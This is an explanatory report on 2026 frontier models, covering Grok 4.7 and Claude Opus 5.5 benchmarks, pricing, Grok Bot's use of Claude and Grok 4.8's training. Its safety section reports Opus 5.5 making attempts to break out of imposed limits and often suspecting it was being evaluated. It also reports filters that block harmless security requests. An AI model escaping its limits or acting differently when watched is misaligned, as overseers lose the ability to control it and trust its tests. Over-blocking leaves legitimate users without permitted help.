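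Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 on three of the seven tests and lost on four. One of its wins was in electrical engineering, on EEBench, which Deutscher describes as a test of chip design. The result is some public evidence that Grok is strong in this area. Previously, the only evidence was Musk's claim in December 2025 that Tesla's chip designers preferred Grok to Claude. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher than Grok 4.7 on EEBench.

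In August Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale then, and it beat Grok 4.7 on DeepSWE and HealthBench in SpaceXAI's own table. Musk later rated Grok 4.7 as about equal to Opus 5.0, which Anthropic had released in July.

One test, GDPval-AA, supports that estimate well. Grok 4.7 scored 1695 on its office-work tasks and Opus 5 scored 1708, so graders should prefer Opus 5's work only about 52% of the time.

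Grok 4.7 kept Grok 4.6's token prices, but independent testing found that it wrote far more output per task, which roughly doubled the cost per task at the highest effort setting, according to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026). Either a smaller length penalty or longer training on long tasks would produce longer output. On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.7 cost $4.69 per task, which Deutscher notes was still less than GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5.1 at their most expensive settings.

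SpaceXAI also rebuilt the model's safeguards. It said Grok 4.7 was better than any other model it had tested at refusing dangerous requests and resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. On HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own benchmark of risky and malicious cyber requests, the model let through 3.3% of the risky requests that could serve attack or defence. The company said the model rarely blocked legitimate security work. Grok 4.7 also scored 62.4% on LatchBio's biosafety benchmark, the best result so far.

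These numbers are encouraging for a company whose chatbot had praised Hitler fourteen months earlier. But SpaceXAI wrote the cyber test itself and named no outside evaluator in the announcement. It was also giving invited security firms access to Grok 4.7's offensive hacking abilities for research on defence.

### What Opus 5.5 could do

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most powerful model to date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the model matches Fable 5.1 "on most work". Fable 5.1 was then the company's best model on general sale and cost two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5.

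Anthropic published results on nine tests, comparing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1, Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 came first on seven, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic深夜放大招* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch. It led all three coding tests, scoring 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 54.4% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 57.8% on CursorBench 4.0. It also scored 1846 on GDPval-AA, 111 points above Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra stayed ahead on AutomationBench, which tests business processes, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research tasks.

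Independent results a month later agreed with much of this. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a newer version of FrontierCode, in which a model changes real open-source software and graders judge whether a maintainer would accept the change. Opus 5.5 led with 46%, four points ahead of the next models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra led with 63% and Opus 5.5 scored 59%, which confirmed Anthropic's report that its own model did not lead on that benchmark.

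Opus 5.5 held the coding lead among Anthropic's models only briefly. On 28 September, the company released Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model at half the price per token. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), it scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about four points more than Opus 5.5. Anthropic recommends Sonnet for well-defined everyday tasks and Opus for complex work that needs careful judgement.

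Anthropic also described several long tasks of the kind people pay for. One early tester used Opus 5.5 to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, work that Anthropic says would have taken an engineering team weeks. Another had it review and repair a 200,000-line program. 凤凰网 reports that Opus 5.5 finished in under three hours, while Opus 5 took over twenty hours and used two and a half times as many tokens.

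In one of the tests Anthropic ran itself, it asked Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 to rewrite HAProxy, a widely used program that distributes internet traffic among servers, from the language C into Rust. Opus took 9.5 hours and cost 51% less than Fable, which took 12 hours. Both new versions passed nearly all of HAProxy's own tests. This is the most convincing of the demonstrations because the people who wrote those tests had no stake in the result.

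In another test, Anthropic asked the model to make every page of a web application load faster without changing what the application did. Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40. Opus 5 made smaller improvements and altered the application's behaviour.

The most striking result came from a financial research test, in which the models wrote reports on companies' quarterly results using a copy of the web where the official announcements were hard to find. An automatic grader checked every number and quotation and failed any report in which even one was made up. Sixteen of Opus 5.5's 18 reports passed, while none by Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 did.

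The jump from none to sixteen probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because of the all-or-nothing rule. If a report contains 50 facts and a model gets each right 95% of the time, only about 8% of its reports will be free of error. At 99.8%, about 90% will be. But the rule is right for an analyst who has to trust the report, and a small gain in reliability per fact can make a useless tool useful.

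The company selling the model chose all these examples, and most came from only one or two attempts. They are good evidence of what Opus 5.5 can do, but weaker evidence of how often it succeeds.

### What Opus 5.5 costs

Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% below Opus 5, and said that typical work would cost 40% less. Output was more than 30% faster. An optional fast mode ran up to 2.5 times as quickly, at double the price.

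The lower token price accounts for only half of the 40% saving. The rest has to come from using fewer tokens or paying less to reread old ones. At 80% of the old price, a model must use 75% as many tokens to bring the bill down to 60%. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), most of that reduction came from Anthropic lowering the default effort setting from "high" to "medium".

In the independent results that Digital Matters cites, Opus 5.5 at its new default setting matched the best score that Opus 5 had reached at maximum effort, for a little over a fifth of the cost. The saving did not come simply from having the model do less work, and customers who kept the default settings got a better model for less money.

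Opus 5.5's headline benchmark scores come from its maximum effort setting, where it used about 119,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5. The price per token was 20% lower, but the model used 63% more tokens, so customers who wanted those scores paid about 30% more per task than before, if the mix of input and output stayed the same.

By late October, Artificial Analysis had tested Opus 5.5 across its range of effort settings. The model scored 35 on the firm's index at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. Some rivals scored nearly as high for less money. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 55 at its maximum setting for $1.27 per task.

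More effort does not always raise the score. Valletta Software's *Best LLM for Coding* reports that on the second edition of ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles, Opus 5.5 scored 93.3% at high effort for $0.41 per task and 91.7% at maximum effort for $1.85. The difference in score is small and could be chance.

### Safety tests and restrictions

Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model in its automated behavior audit, which puts Claude in nearly 2,000 simulated situations. In a separate test of whether a model tries to break out of the limits placed on it, Opus 5.5 made about 85% fewer attempts than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic rated the remaining attempts as minor and that the model reported them itself.

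Gray Swan, an outside firm, tested how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 tied for the lowest rate of successful attacks among the models tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, also reports some weaker results. Without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agentic tests. It also helped more often with legitimate security work, so the company had made the model more willing to comply with requests in general. In long conversations, it handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did but did worse on surveillance and influence operations.

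Opus 5.5 often seemed to suspect that Anthropic was evaluating it, which makes the audit a less reliable guide to how it behaves with real users. Anthropic acknowledged this problem and said that tests before release can't reliably find every kind of failure.

Two outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, had access for ten business days and used five tasks. It wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development (METR, 2026). Anthropic's own answer was no. It rated Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in this kind of research, but said the model was far from replacing its scientists and that outside testing was consistent with that view.

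METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary. METR also said that it did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it has the goals and values its makers intended. METR's work is therefore not evidence for Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is its best-behaved model, which rests mainly on Anthropic's own audit.

The most important practical restriction concerns cybersecurity. On every cyber test in the system card, Opus 5.5 equalled or beat the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore passes most cybersecurity requests to the older, weaker Opus 4.8. Users can still ask Opus 5.5 to find and fix flaws in software they are developing. Anthropic admits that its filters also catch harmless requests, and says it set them cautiously while it tries to reduce these mistakes. It planned to give approved security professionals wider access in the following weeks.

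Similar restrictions apply to biology. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with inventing new ones, and gave it the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Academic laboratories and drug companies can apply for fuller access.

These restrictions could matter more than any score to someone who tests computer systems for a living, who may pay for Opus 5.5 and get Opus 4.8 instead. Grok 4.7 could well be more useful for that job if SpaceXAI is right that it seldom blocks legitimate work.

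### Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 side by side

Neither company included the other's new model in its launch results. SpaceXAI published a day too early, and Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 only with OpenAI's models and its own. Three tests nevertheless have a published score for both:

| Test | Grok 4.7, extra high | Opus 5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 1695 | 1846 | 151 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 38.0% | 66.4% | 28.4 points |
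| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 57.8% | 11.5 points |

Opus 5.5 leads on all three. The Elo gap on GDPval-AA means graders should prefer its work about 70% of the time. SpaceXAI labels this test "GDPval", but both companies give Fable 5.1 a score of 1735, so they almost certainly used the same scale.

GDPval-AA is the only one of the three that comes from an independent testing firm. Each company reported its own Terminal-Bench score, and self-reported scores can be slightly high. For example, Anthropic reported 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5, but when Artificial Analysis ran the test, the top score was 67%, from the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Sonnet 5.5 must have scored 67% or less. An error of a few points would not explain the 28-point gap.

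SpaceXAI's own table shows Grok 4.7 well behind Fable 5.1 on both coding tests, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on both. Together, these results indicate that Opus 5.5 outperformed Grok 4.7 on these tests. SpaceXAI had no reason to understate Grok's score, since SpaceX owns CursorBench.

Grok 4.7 may still have been better than Opus 5.5 at some things. It scored nearly three times as high as Fable 5.1 on legal work and led it by almost eight points in electrical engineering, but Anthropic published no Opus 5.5 score for either test. The legal result calls for some caution because Fable 5.1 scored only 6.7%, while the older Fable 5 scored 11.3% on the same test in August. Newer models seldom get that much worse at law, so the test may be noisy, or Fable 5.1 may have run under different conditions.

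One user made the unsupported claim that Grok 4.7 had won on "Frontier v4". SpaceXAI's announcement includes no test of that name. The closest match is FrontierCode, which was at version 1.1 in September and moved to version 2.0 on 27 October. Opus 5.5 led on version 1.1 in Anthropic's results and on version 2.0 in Artificial Analysis's results. The user may have meant Terminal-Bench 4.0 or CursorBench 4.0, but Opus 5.5 beat Grok 4.7 on those too.

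Grok 4.7 has no published score on the Artificial Analysis index, unlike Opus 5.5, but the October results suggest that it scored 50 or less. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. This limit assumes that Artificial Analysis had tested Grok 4.7 by then, which is likely given how promptly it tested the two previous versions. Grok 4.7 would then have been at least eight points behind Opus 5.5.

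Grok 4.7's clearest advantage is price. It costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for input and less than a third as much for output. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Grok's prices still double on prompts above 200,000 tokens. Opus 5.5's prices are the same at any length, so above that point Grok's advantage shrinks and input costs the same on both models.

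Agents reread their earlier work at every step. Companies cache that text and charge less for reading it again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Opus 5.5. Grok 4.6 cost $0.50, according to Artificial Analysis, and SpaceXAI says it serves Grok 4.7 at the same price.

Suppose an agent takes in 200,000 tokens of new text, rereads 10 million from the cache and writes 100,000, and that no single prompt is long enough to trigger Grok's higher rates. The bill would be:

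| Item | Grok 4.7 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New text | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Rereading from the cache | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| Writing | $0.60 | $2.00 |
| Total | $6.00 | $5.00 |

Opus would be cheaper here, even though its main prices are two to three times as high. The $1.00 includes Anthropic's charge for putting text into the cache. In practice, the two models would not use the same number of tokens. Grok 4.6 needed only about half as many steps as Opus 5 on long office projects, and if that is also true of Grok 4.7, it would reread much less text. Grok is clearly cheaper for short tasks with little rereading, but a buyer would have to measure the cost of both models for long agentic work.

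The test results support describing Grok 4.7 as "not as good" as Opus 5.5, at least in coding and office work. They also help explain Musk's November remark. If he was right that Grok 4.7 was about equal to Opus 5, then to match Opus 5.5, Grok 4.8 had to close the full gap between the two Opus models, which was 138 points on GDPval-AA.

### Why Opus 5.5's 58 can be better than Grok 4.6's 61

Opus 5.5 entered the Artificial Analysis index in first place in September, with a score of 58. Grok 4.6 had scored 61 on the same index in August, so it would look like the better model from the scores alone.

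The index had changed in between. Grok 4.6's score comes from version 4.1. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, which dropped a science test called GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it. The firm added two harder tests of office work and doubled the weight, from 20% to 40%, of tests whose questions or answers are kept secret to prevent developers from training their models on them. It soon changed the index again, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives the score of 58 under version 4.3.2, which combines ten tests. "With fallback" means another model may answer when Anthropic's safeguards block a request, so the score reflects roughly what a customer would get.

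Replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's score. If a test counts for 10% of the index, and a model scores 90% on the old test and 30% on its replacement, the model's index score falls by six points even though the model has not changed.

The Fable scores show that something like this happened. Fable 5 scored 62 in August. Its successor, Fable 5.1, led the index a few weeks before Opus 5.5 launched, but scored 53 at the time of the launch. Anthropic is unlikely to have made its best public model nine points worse.

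Scores on individual tests shifted too. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 1753 on GDPval-AA at high effort. In SpaceXAI's September results, the same model at the same setting scored 1605. Artificial Analysis had reset the rating scale in version 4.2 to make the ratings more stable, so the 148-point drop is not evidence that Grok got worse.

Subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for this, because a change of tests affects models differently. Version 5 of the index, from 27 October, included two new tests and new editions of three others. Opus 5.5 scored 58 again, but GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, so Opus 5.5's lead shrank from five points to one. The identical 58 is a coincidence, since the tests were different. The new tests also cost more to run, at $10.04 per task for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, up from $5.98.

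Opus 5.5 clearly beat Grok 4.6 on individual tests where both models took the same version. It scored 57.8% to Grok's 40.4% on CursorBench 4.0, 66.4% to 20.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 241 points higher on GDPval-AA, a large enough lead for graders to prefer its work about four times out of five.

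## October 2026: SpaceX puts Claude Opus 5.5 into Grok Bot

On 7 October 2026, fifteen days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Musk said on X that the model would be used in Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's agent app, which had launched in August. He wrote that SpaceX "will use the best back end model for any given task", as Constantin reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (2026). He also named Midjourney, which makes images, and Suno, which makes music.

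A Grok Bot team member who posts as Lauren went further that day and wrote that all bots ran on Opus 5.5, according to 송's *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명* (2026), a Korean news article. Lauren added that a bot could start extra cloud agents on any model Cursor offers. Opus was apparently the main model, which reads the user's request, plans the work and can hand parts of it to other models, including Grok.

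SpaceXAI used Suno because it had no music model of its own. But it had already trained Grok 4.7, then only sixteen days old, to do the work it gave to Opus.

### How Grok Bot sends work to a model

xAI's *Grok Bot security*, a documentation page last updated on 23 November, describes the path of a request. The app sends it to Cursor's servers, which choose a model and pass the prompt to the company that runs it. The model replies with text or with an instruction to use a tool, for example to open a web page. Grok Bot carries out the instruction, often on a cloud computer reserved for that user, and returns the result to the model, which decides on the next step. The finished answer appears under the name Grok Bot, whichever company made the model.

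Engineers call the software that chooses the model a router. Miranda reports in *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA* (2026) that Musk said this router sends simple questions to small, fast models and complex ones to large models.

A router has to classify a request before any model answers it. One common method is to estimate each model's chance of success, multiply it by the value of a success, and subtract the cost. In this invented example, a success is worth $5.

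| Request and model | Chance of success | Cost | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, small model | 98% | $0.01 | $4.89 |
| Simple, large model | 99% | $0.10 | $4.85 |
| Hard, small model | 30% | $0.05 | $1.45 |
| Hard, large model | 75% | $0.60 | $3.15 |

The router sends the simple request to the small model and the hard one to the large model, as in Musk's rule. But the large model is slightly more likely to succeed at both. Musk also promised users "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome", which would mean using the large model every time if only the quality of the answer mattered. So "best" probably takes cost or speed into account too.

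Cursor sells programmers a separate router with modes called Cost, Balance and Intelligence, according to Cursor's *Available models*. By default, the router hides which model answered so users judge the results on their merits.

### Grok Bot used Claude before the announcement

Grok Bot had been using Claude since about the beginning of September, though Constantin implies that it ran only on SpaceX's own models until SpaceX added Claude Opus 5.5. In *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user reported that the account's usage records showed requests to Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, but the user had selected neither model. Cursor's staff replied that Grok Bot had selected both.

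This earlier use is in one way better evidence of Claude's quality than the October announcement, because SpaceX got no publicity from it and could hardly have meant it as a compliment to Anthropic. But Cursor already sold access to Claude, so adding it to Grok Bot would have taken little work. The requests also went to Opus 5 at low effort and Grok 4.6 at high effort, which suggests that SpaceX was already balancing quality against cost.

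### What SpaceX disclosed about data and cost

Some people replied to Musk's post asking what would happen to their conversations when Grok Bot sent them to outside companies. 송 reports that Musk offered little explanation. According to the documentation, if a customer turns on Privacy Mode, model providers may not train on the data or keep it, although they may store material that their safety filters flag. Cursor's staff confirmed in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, another forum thread, that the ban on training also covers xAI.

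Business customers cannot stop Grok Bot from using outside models. Many companies give Cursor a list of the models their staff may use, but xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* says the list does not apply to Grok Bot. An earlier version of the security page said Grok Bot followed the list by default, but did not guarantee it. Large customers can have their own security server check each request before a model receives it.

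SpaceXAI also reduced what customers can see. In the earlier version, xAI said that usage records showed which model had served each request and that billing depended on that model. According to the November version, the records list everything as Grok Bot usage, the mix of models can change, and no supplier has a guaranteed place. Lauren's statement is therefore good evidence for early October, but nobody outside the company can easily tell how much of Grok Bot still ran on Opus when Musk praised the model in November.

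Neither Musk's post nor the documentation gives the price SpaceX pays Anthropic. Grok Bot comes with a SuperGrok subscription or most paid Cursor plans, each with a weekly allowance. The user who started the forum thread said $275 of Cursor credits had disappeared while some of that allowance remained. Cursor's staff first said that credits are used only after the allowance runs out, then accepted that this account's credits had been falling before then. Another user later wrote that Cursor had fixed the problem.

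### The computing lease

Much more money flows from Anthropic to SpaceX. Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing power at Colossus 1, SpaceX's older AI data centre, as TMTPost reported in June. Google pays about $920 million a month under a similar contract. Miranda, citing a report from May, says Anthropic's commitment runs until 2029.

Published figures for the size of the lease differ. 송 gives more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1, while the figure attributed to SpaceX's filings is about 325,000. The larger figure probably includes chips at Colossus 2, which also supplies Anthropic.

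The lease is attractive to SpaceX because it had been using only about 11% of Colossus 1's computing capacity, according to TMTPost. Most of the rent therefore comes from equipment that was doing little for Grok. But the contract has a 90-day termination clause, which TMTPost treats as Musk's way to take the computing power back whenever he wants. If Anthropic can also use the clause, SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion in rent at any time and has a good reason to keep Anthropic happy.

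SpaceX almost certainly pays a small fraction as much for Claude as Anthropic pays for computing. Grok Bot had 418,000 weekly users in mid-September, according to a Bloomberg figure that 송 cites. One forum user reported that Grok Bot had used 52 million Claude Opus tokens in less than a week. At Opus 5.5's prices, those tokens would cost about $10 if all were cached, the cheapest kind, and more otherwise. If every weekly user cost SpaceX $10 a week, it would pay about $18 million a month, or 1.4% of what Anthropic pays for computing. Each user would have to cost about $690 a week for the two payments to match.

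SpaceX and Anthropic became close within a few months. Miranda recounts that in February Musk accused Claude of hating white men, heterosexuals and Chinese people, and called this misanthropic and evil. By May, when SpaceX leased Anthropic the computing power, Anthropic's leaders had impressed him. In July he called the company the leader in AI, and by October he was buying its model. Some of the Claude answers SpaceX pays for may come from chips it owns.

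The February attack was about Claude's values, so it did not conflict with his earlier praise for the quality of Anthropic's models.

### How strong the evidence from Grok Bot is

Musk loses almost nothing by praising Opus, but using it in Grok Bot costs SpaceX money, shows customers that Grok was not the company's first choice, and makes one of its products depend on a competitor. TMTPost argues that Musk keeps building his own models partly to avoid such dependence, because Tesla, SpaceX and X all need AI. He would have had strong reasons to use Grok 4.7 if it had been as good as Opus 5.5 at running bots.

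Grok should also have had an advantage, since SpaceXAI had trained it on Grok Bot's own software. SpaceX could watch both models work for real users, which no public benchmark measures. Its choice of Opus 5.5 fits the published tests, where that model was well ahead in coding and office work.

SpaceX runs Grok on its own chips, so it pays for electricity and the use of those chips instead of the list price, while the fee for Claude goes to another company. Using Opus would therefore save SpaceX money only if it could earn more from those chips elsewhere, for instance by renting them to another tenant. This is true even for long tasks that reread a lot of earlier text, where Opus can be the cheaper model at list prices.

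Other explanations are harder to dismiss. OpenAI had decided to withdraw its models from Cursor's managed service, and IDC (2026), a market research firm, expected this to make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic. Opus may therefore have faced weaker competition than the whole market offered, although Cursor's help page still recommends GPT-5.6 Sol for complex work. OpenAI's withdrawal matters little for the comparison with Grok, which was certainly available. A shortage of capacity could matter more, since Musk's announcement came a day after users had trouble reaching Grok, though SpaceXAI gave no official cause. Sending work to Anthropic would have eased a shortage, but a temporary one would not explain why Grok Bot was using Claude weeks earlier.

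The main counterevidence is Cursor's marketing. Its help page calls Grok 4.7 its flagship, built for the hardest and longest tasks, which is roughly the work that Grok Bot used Opus for. A company has a motive to promote the model it owns, so its choice of model for its own app deserves more weight than the help page's description.

All of this concerns Grok 4.7. Grok 4.8 was a later model, which SpaceXAI also tried inside Grok Bot. The October decision shows how far behind Grok was then and makes Musk's judgement of Grok 4.8 more believable, but SpaceX did not compare the unfinished Grok 4.8 with Opus when it made that decision.

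### Musk's motives in November

The simplest explanation for Musk's November remark is that he meant it. He had praised Claude before Anthropic became his customer, and he was using Opus 5.5 in his own app. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reported that he had also privately told Cursor's staff in August that his AI company had fallen behind. If he had only wanted to please Anthropic, he would have had no reason to say this to his own employees.

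Musk may still have wanted to please Anthropic. It pays SpaceX $15 billion a year under a deal that it may be possible to end on 90 days' notice, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Praise from a well-known rival could help that sale, and a richer Anthropic could rent more computing power from SpaceX. This motive explains "masterpiece" well but "not as good" less well, because Musk could have complimented Opus 5.5 without ranking his own unreleased model below it.

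Praise for Opus could also help sell Grok Bot, since someone who read that Opus 5.5 was a masterpiece might be pleased to get it with a Grok subscription. But Grok Bot does not promise customers any particular model or show them which one they are using. A reader who wanted Opus could more easily buy it from Anthropic, and Musk's reported answer does not direct anyone to Grok Bot.

He also had SpaceX's shareholders to consider, and his prediction for Grok 4.7 had just failed. If they expected little from Grok 4.8, an average launch would not disappoint them, and the forecast for Grok 5 gave them something better to wait for. This would explain both his concession about Grok 4.8 and his promise about Grok 5. But Musk had usually raised expectations before a launch, and telling investors that the next product will be second-best does immediate harm.

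These motives are compatible, and Musk's words alone don't reveal which he had, because he could have written the same reply whether he was sincere or calculating. It is easier to estimate how the motives affect the remark's value as evidence. Suppose there was a 75% chance, or odds of 3 to 1, that Grok 4.8 trailed Opus 5.5 before Musk's remark is taken into account. Suppose also that he would make such a remark 60% of the time if Grok trailed and 10% of the time if it did not. The remark is then six times as likely if Grok trailed, so the odds rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%. If his business interests made him willing to say it 30% of the time even when Grok did not trail, the odds rise only to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

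The percentages are invented, but any reasonable choice would give a similar result. Musk's motives weaken his remark as evidence, but it still favors Opus 5.5, and much of the case for Opus 5.5 predates it.

Independent tests of the finished Grok 4.8 could show whether Musk was deliberately lowering expectations. A clear win over Opus 5.5 would suggest that he was, or that he had misjudged the model, while a clear loss would fit a sincere forecast. Neither result would show how much he wanted to please Anthropic. His behaviour after the lease ends and Anthropic stops paying him would be more informative, especially if he kept praising Claude.

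## Grok 4.8 in development, September to December 2026

SpaceXAI had not released Grok 4.8 by 6 December 2026, so outside testers could not yet check Musk's November statement that it trailed Claude Opus 5.5. When he first gave details of the model in mid-September, he expected it to move quickly through its last stage of training.

### The schedule

On 14 September, a week before Grok 4.7 came out, Musk said that Grok 4.8 would have 2.5 trillion parameters and that SpaceXAI was training it with new software written in C++. Training would finish that week and reinforcement learning would begin, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). IT之家 also reported that Musk promised a clear improvement that day.

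On 10 November, 57 days later, Musk said that pretraining was complete and that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning. The model was late by then, as 快科技's *2.5万亿参数 马斯克再谈Grok 4.8大模型* (2026) says a release would normally have come at the end of October. That date probably reflects the company's monthly release schedule. In June he had promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 had followed at intervals of five or six weeks.

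In early October, between the two announcements, Musk mentioned a particularly fast variant of Grok 4.8. According to *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026), a German news item relaying a report from the site TestingCatalog, he said that most Grok Bot requests were simple and that this variant was the one to answer them. The article doesn't make clear whether it was already doing so. It was more likely a plan, since a Grok Bot team member said on 7 October that all bots ran on Opus 5.5. If the variant was already in use, SpaceXAI must have fine-tuned at least one version of Grok 4.8 by then, because a model that had only been pretrained could not have served customers.

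Reinforcement learning may have begun some time before Musk announced it. He said on 10 November that the model's scores were rising, so SpaceXAI must already have tested several successive versions. He also planned to let some Grok Bot users try the model later that week. Grok 4.5 had about four weeks of reinforcement learning before its first private trial, so starting a trial of Grok 4.8 within days would have been much faster.

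Grok 4.5 offers a comparison for the schedule. In late May Musk announced that its base model had finished training and that reinforcement learning would begin in a few days, and Axios reported its release on 8 July.

| Stage | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | Late May | Due by about 20 September |
| Start of reinforcement learning | Due a few days later | Due the same week, announced 10 November |
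| First limited trial | Announced 28 June | Planned for mid-November |
| General release | 8 July | Not by 6 December |

Grok 4.5 reached general release about six weeks after its pretraining ended. Grok 4.8 had not been released by 6 December, eleven weeks after its pretraining was scheduled to end.

### JAX and SGLang

Musk attributed the delay partly to a rewrite of the company's software. EconoTimes reports that SpaceXAI replaced two widely used programs, JAX and SGLang, with its own systems in C and C++.

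JAX is a Google library for training models. Each step of training requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the penalty for a wrong prediction. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts 3w when the right answer is 5, and the penalty is the square of the error. If w is 2, the prediction is 6 and the penalty is 1. Calculus gives a slope of 6, so raising w by 0.01 would add about 0.06 to the penalty, and training should lower w. JAX calculates these slopes automatically, for trillions of parameters, from formulas that a programmer writes in Python. It then translates the calculation into instructions for the chips and divides the work among them.

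SGLang runs existing models. It groups requests from many users so that a chip can work on several at once, and stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token.

Reinforcement learning needs both kinds of software because the company has to run the model on tasks and then train it by adjusting its parameters. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a post from LMSYS, the research group behind SGLang, describes a loop in which SGLang generates the attempts, a grader marks them, and the training software updates the parameters. The next round starts with the improved model.

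### Why running speed matters

Generating the attempts is often the slowest part of the reinforcement learning loop, because the model has to generate its text one token at a time. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a document at once.

According to 量子位's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！新模型性能追平Opus更快还更省，Token直接砍到1/4* (2026), Grok 4.5 wrote up to 80 tokens a second at launch. At that speed, an attempt of 60,000 tokens takes twelve and a half minutes, plus any time spent waiting for tools. 量子位 adds that SpaceXAI had yet to introduce faster software for running the model, which might double the speed. The same attempt would then take a little over six minutes. Grok 4.7's training already included many tasks that take hours, and a round of training can't use an attempt until the attempt is finished.

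A hypothetical example shows how much time the company could save by speeding up each part. Suppose one round takes 100 minutes with the old software.

| Software | Writing attempts | Tools and grading | Updating parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 min | 10 min | 30 min | 100 min |
| Updating ten times as fast | 60 min | 10 min | 3 min | 73 min |
| Writing ten times as fast | 6 min | 10 min | 30 min | 46 min |
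| Both ten times as fast | 6 min | 10 min | 3 min | 19 min |

Faster training software alone saves only about a quarter of the time, because writing the attempts still takes an hour. SpaceXAI therefore has a good reason to replace SGLang as well as JAX. If both parts ran ten times as fast, the whole round would be only about five times as fast, because the tools and graders would take as long as before. In 30 days of continuous training, the old software would complete 432 rounds and the new software about 2,270.

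Musk's own argument for the rewrite was speed, but writing both programs itself could also help SpaceXAI with accuracy. The software that runs the model gives each token a probability, and the training software recalculates that probability to determine how to adjust the model. Two programs from different makers round numbers slightly differently. If their probabilities differ by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the probabilities of a 1,000-token text differ by a factor of 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. The training software would then be correcting a model that behaves somewhat differently from the one that produced the text. A company that controls both programs can make them do the arithmetic the same way.

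### How much the rewrite could gain

Musk had announced the project in May. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reports that the first version of the training software was then almost complete and that engineers had designed it for one cluster of 220,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Removing general-purpose software layers should let the software use those chips more fully. Musk said it could be more than ten times as fast as JAX on very large training runs.

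A gain that large is possible only if the old software was wasting most of the hardware's capacity, which it may have been. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said xAI's JAX software used less than 10% of the chips' computing capacity for training, according to gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*. TMTPost gave a similar figure of 11% for Colossus 1, and the two may describe the same problem. Chips can be in use all day and still do little useful arithmetic if they spend most of that time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

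The SemiAnalysis figure also limits what the rewrite can achieve. To become ten times as fast, software that uses 10% of the capacity would have to use 100%, and no large training run gets near that because some waiting is unavoidable. If it started at 5%, it would have to reach 50%, which is difficult but imaginable. So Musk's factor of ten makes sense only if JAX was using well under a tenth of the capacity. A smaller improvement, from 8% to 32%, would still cut a twelve-week training run to three weeks.

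Smaller speedups would help reinforcement learning too. In the invented example, if writing became twice as fast and updating four times as fast, a round would take 47.5 minutes instead of 100.

### Why it cost time

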